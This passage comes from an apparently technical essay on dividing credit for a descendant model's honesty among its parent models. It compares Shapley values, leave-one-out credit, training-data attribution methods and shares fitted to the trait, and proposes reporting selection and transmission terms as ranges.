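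To use Shapley values as shares, we divide them by the total gain of 0.7, which gives Elm 0.57 and Fir 0.43. This can give misleading shares when parents have opposite effects. If one parent raised honesty by 0.4 and another lowered it by 0.3, their shares would be 4 and −3. *CoGameReg* (2026), which combines models that predict the properties of underground rock, sets negative Shapley values to zero before rescaling. That makes sense for choosing useful predictors, but in a study of values it would hide that one parent made the student less honest. When parents have opposite effects, it would be better to report the contributions directly and use another rule for the table.

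### A baseline with no parents

The student with neither teacher scored 0.2, but it still had an ancestor, the model whose weights it started from. If that model was in last year's population, leaving it out of the table can change the result considerably. Suppose last year's scores were 0.9 for Elm, 0.8 for Fir and 0.2 for the starting model, and the student's final score is 0.9. With shares of 4/7 for Elm and 3/7 for Fir, the predicted score is 0.86, so the student seems to have gained 0.04 in training. If the starting model also gets credit for 0.2 of the student's 0.9, the shares become 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, the predicted score falls to 0.71 and the gain rises to 0.19.

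But the starting model's share depends on where the scale's zero is. If the test counted dishonest answers instead, the student would score 0.8 with neither teacher and 0.1 with both, so the starting model's share would be 0.8/0.1, or 8. Elm's and Fir's shares of the change would still be 4/7 and 3/7.

Treating the starting weights as one more member of the group doesn't solve this, because the empty group would then be a network with random weights and no teachers. That network would write gibberish, which is neither honest nor dishonest. *MASS* (2026), which uses Shapley values in self-distillation, sets the value of the empty group to zero, but any such number would be a convention for an honesty score. The experiment on Z avoided the problem by making A and C slightly more or less honest instead of removing them.

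### The cost of retraining

Exact Shapley values require a version of the descendant for every combination of parents, or 2ⁿ versions for n parents. That means 4 versions for Elm and Fir, 512 for the nine sources listed for Llama-Nemotron, and nearly 17 million for the 24 models that answered prompts for Apertus. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 versions.

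Merges take much less compute. Four parents have only eleven combinations of two or more, and a developer can make each by averaging the parents' weight files. Maiti and colleagues used Shapley values to check their choice of parents among four mathematics models.

For students, a developer can train on a sample of the combinations and estimate the rest. *MASS* fits one number per member to the sampled results and requires the numbers to add up to the whole group's gain. Elm and Fir give gains of 0.3 and 0.2 separately and 0.7 together, so the fit adds half of the remaining 0.2 to each. The results, 0.4 and 0.3, are exactly the Shapley values. A developer can also group related parents. Treating the Llama-Nemotron sources as four families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Mixtral) would reduce 512 versions to 16, but it would not distinguish models within a family.

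### Estimating influence without retraining

Data attribution methods try to estimate how training examples affected a model without training it again. The best known use influence functions. At the end of training, the gradients of the n examples, meaning the slopes of their losses with respect to the weights, should cancel out. Removing an example with gradient g upsets this balance by g/n, and the weights move by about H⁻¹g/n to restore it. H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the training loss curves. If t is the gradient of the loss on an honest answer to a test question, removing the example changes that loss by about:

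tᵀH⁻¹g/n

A positive result means the example made the honest answer more likely. In principle, adding up the results for all of A's answers would give A's influence on Z.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes several obstacles. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and the Hessian of a language model is too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. Even exact leave-one-out effects vary with the randomness of retraining and can miss what the model learned from a group of similar examples together.

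To test the method, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the text that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The properties tested could be filtered out of the training text and probably depended on specific examples. Honesty is harder to filter out and may come from many kinds of text. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Kowal and others (2026), who found that standard influence scores tend to select examples that share a question's general concepts instead of the trait under study. For an honesty question about medicine, the scores might therefore select mostly medical texts.

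Attribution is harder when many training documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, the TRAK method recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents. With fifty per fact, it recovered fewer than 10 per cent. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Z's case is closer to the one with fifty documents per fact, because a teacher's habits usually appear in thousands of its answers.

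Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy. The usual training loss gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, even if those words express the relevant fact. They corrected for this and scored only the most influential words in each document, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On another dataset, they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, factual accuracy fell by 23 to 46 per cent with the improved scores, compared with 7 to 30 per cent with the original scores. *DATE-LM* (2025) also found that removing highly ranked examples made a retrained model less likely to repeat false facts that the researchers had planted.

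These experiments mostly test whether a method ranks the right documents near the top, but a parentage table needs totals for whole groups of documents. The linear datamodeling score comes closer to testing those totals. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes a version of this score by retraining GPT-2 on 100 random halves of the data, predicting each result by adding up influence scores, and calculating the rank correlation between predictions and results.

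*MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports this score for MAGIC, a method that traces influence through every step of training. The score was only 0.17 to 0.22 over the full training of an 86-million-parameter model, but 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model. The results for short stretches are encouraging for distillation, which can also be short. Chang and colleagues trained their merged student for only 50 updates, for example, but their models were far larger, so MAGIC would need testing at that scale. An honesty test with hundreds of questions would also require a lot of computation, since each question needs its own scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to share this computation across many predictions, and tests its method on a 92-million-parameter language model.

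The shares also depend on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Scores agreed moderately among methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or overlapping words, but agreed little across kinds. An analyst could therefore try several methods and pick the one whose shares gave the answer they preferred. For now, data attribution seems better suited to choosing which parents to test by retraining than to filling in the table.

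### Shares fitted to the trait itself

Choosing the shares that best explain the descendant's score can be misleading. Fitting Y's shares this way made merging look harmless, and the same can happen with students. Half shares predict Z's 0.60 perfectly, but if Z had scored 0.45, a share of 0.25 for A would have predicted that perfectly too.

If the analyst fits the shares for both Y and Z, the transmission term for the whole population is +0.017. All of it comes from X, which has only one parent and therefore no shares to fit. In a population of mostly merges and students, this procedure would nearly always make values appear to pass on faithfully.

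The population's transmission term is zero when each of Z's two parents gets a half share. If the analyst chose equal shares in advance because nothing was known about the parents' influence, the zero is a finding that depends on the equal-shares rule. If the analyst chose them because they reproduced Z's score, Z's part of the term is zero by construction and gives no evidence about transmission. The tables would look identical in both cases, so readers need to know how and when the analyst chose the shares.

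Fitting the shares on one set of honesty questions and measuring transmission on another would not solve this. If Z scores 0.60 on both sets, the share fitted to one still predicts the score on the other. Causal shares also use honesty scores, but they are estimated from how students respond to changes in their parents. The predicted score can therefore differ from the actual one, as the gain of 0.04 for Elm and Fir's student shows.

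Developers can create a related problem if they choose a merge recipe by its score on a test that an analyst later uses. Maiti and colleagues tried different weights for their three remaining models and kept the weights that scored best on the tool-calling test, which were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. They acknowledge this reliance on test scores and checked the merge on three other tests. The predicted scores below are averages of the parents' scores using those weights.

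| Test | Predicted from parents | Merge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, used to choose the weights | 72.2 | 80.7 | +8.5 |
| Following instructions | 68.2 | 74.0 | +5.8 |
| Difficult reasoning | 83.8 | 85.7 | +1.9 |
| Common sense | 83.5 | 83.9 | +0.4 |

The recipe shares are accurate, and the merge beat its prediction on every test, but the gain was largest on the test used to choose the recipe. Part of the gain may come from picking the best of many candidate merges. This is a form of selection, but it appears as transmission because the rejected merges never entered the population. The tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement, so we can't tell from these figures how large that part is.

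Analysts can avoid this circularity by fixing the shares before they measure the trait, using the recipe, the training record or other traits. For instance, they could estimate A's share of Z from how far Z's writing style moved from C's towards A's. Shares fixed this way can still be wrong. The training record gives no share for C, and style may pass from teacher to student more easily than honesty, just as Xiaomi's student caught up with its teachers in mathematics but not in web research.

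### Causal facts or bookkeeping?

One view is that a share should record what a parent contributed to the trait, since the analysis is meant to advise developers on which models to build from. By this standard, shares based on how much of the training data each parent wrote can be badly wrong. This was the case for EuroLLM, which wrote some of Apertus's training data, because Apertus mostly learned to avoid EuroLLM's answers.

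The opposing view is that shares are bookkeeping conventions, which the analyst only has to state. People can use the Price equation with few restrictions. Frank (1997) writes in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis* that its two terms "may be interpreted in a wide variety of ways".

Even causal shares involve a convention. Frank describes a trait as a sum of effects, one for each factor that is present, and estimates the effects by regression. If students with both teachers, only Elm, only Fir and neither are equally common, regression gives effects of 0.4 for Elm and 0.3 for Fir, the same as the Shapley values. If nearly all students have both teachers, and most of the others lack just one, the estimates approach 0.5 and 0.4, the leave-one-out credits. If nearly all have neither, and most of the others have just one, they approach 0.3 and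 0.2. So Elm's effect depends on which students the analyst averages over, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

Biologists make similar choices. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) describes two hypothetical types of organism that always split in two, one faster than the other. They have equal fitness if we count offspring per individual, but the faster type has higher fitness if we measure growth per day. The paper accepts that modellers can choose a framework to suit their purpose, but treats this as a problem for anyone who wants to define selection as a single real process.

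The bookkeeping view seems right about the equation, which balances with any shares. It is less satisfactory when somebody uses the result to recommend a change, because a convention doesn't show what would have happened if developers had chosen other parents. Causal shares are therefore worth reporting when an experiment is feasible, along with the baseline, what replaced each missing parent, and which combinations were averaged.

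### Reporting a range

Here are the results of the five rules for X, Y and Z. Similarity means similarity between the models' weights. The causal shares come from the invented experiment on Z, where A's share of the credit was between 0.625 and 0.875.

| Rule | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|
| One main parent (A or B for Y, C for Z) | −0.20 to −0.10 | +0.05 to +0.15 |
| Equal shares | −0.05 | 0 |
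| Recipe or data shares | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Similarity shares | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Causal shares for Z, recipe shares for Y | −0.025 to +0.025 | −0.075 to −0.025 |

Some of these are not defensible, since a single main parent makes no sense for an equal merge and similarity between weights can't identify a teacher. Without an experiment, the analyst has little basis for excluding any division of Z between A and C, so selection could be anywhere from −0.15 to +0.05 and transmission anywhere from +0.10 to −0.10. The experiment narrows both ranges. Throughout the narrower range, training lowers honesty, but the choice of ancestors could have raised or lowered it.

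A study of a real population could report its results in the same way:

1. Before testing this year's models, publish the parentage table with a source and a plausible range for every share.
2. Calculate both terms for each defensible rule, applying it to the whole population.
3. Report the terms in pairs, because a higher selection term always means a lower transmission term when the total is fixed.
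4. State which conclusions hold over the whole range. If a term changes sign within it, say so instead of publishing the midpoint.

Finding the extremes is easy because both terms change in proportion to each share. The selection term is highest when every descendant's most honest possible parent gets as much credit as its range allows. But with many models, these extremes can exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common students, each with two possible parents whose scores differ by 0.4, and each share is uncertain over a range of 0.5. If every share is wrong in the same direction, the selection term can vary over a range of 0.2. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the range, the typical error in the selection term is about 0.002.

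Errors from a single rule will often be correlated. For example, a rule that ignores starting weights gives teachers too much credit in every student. If teachers are usually more honest than the models they train, the selection term will then be too high every time. A few retraining experiments on different kinds of student would help measure that bias. Developers can also help by publishing how they made each model, as Maiti and colleagues recommend for merges.
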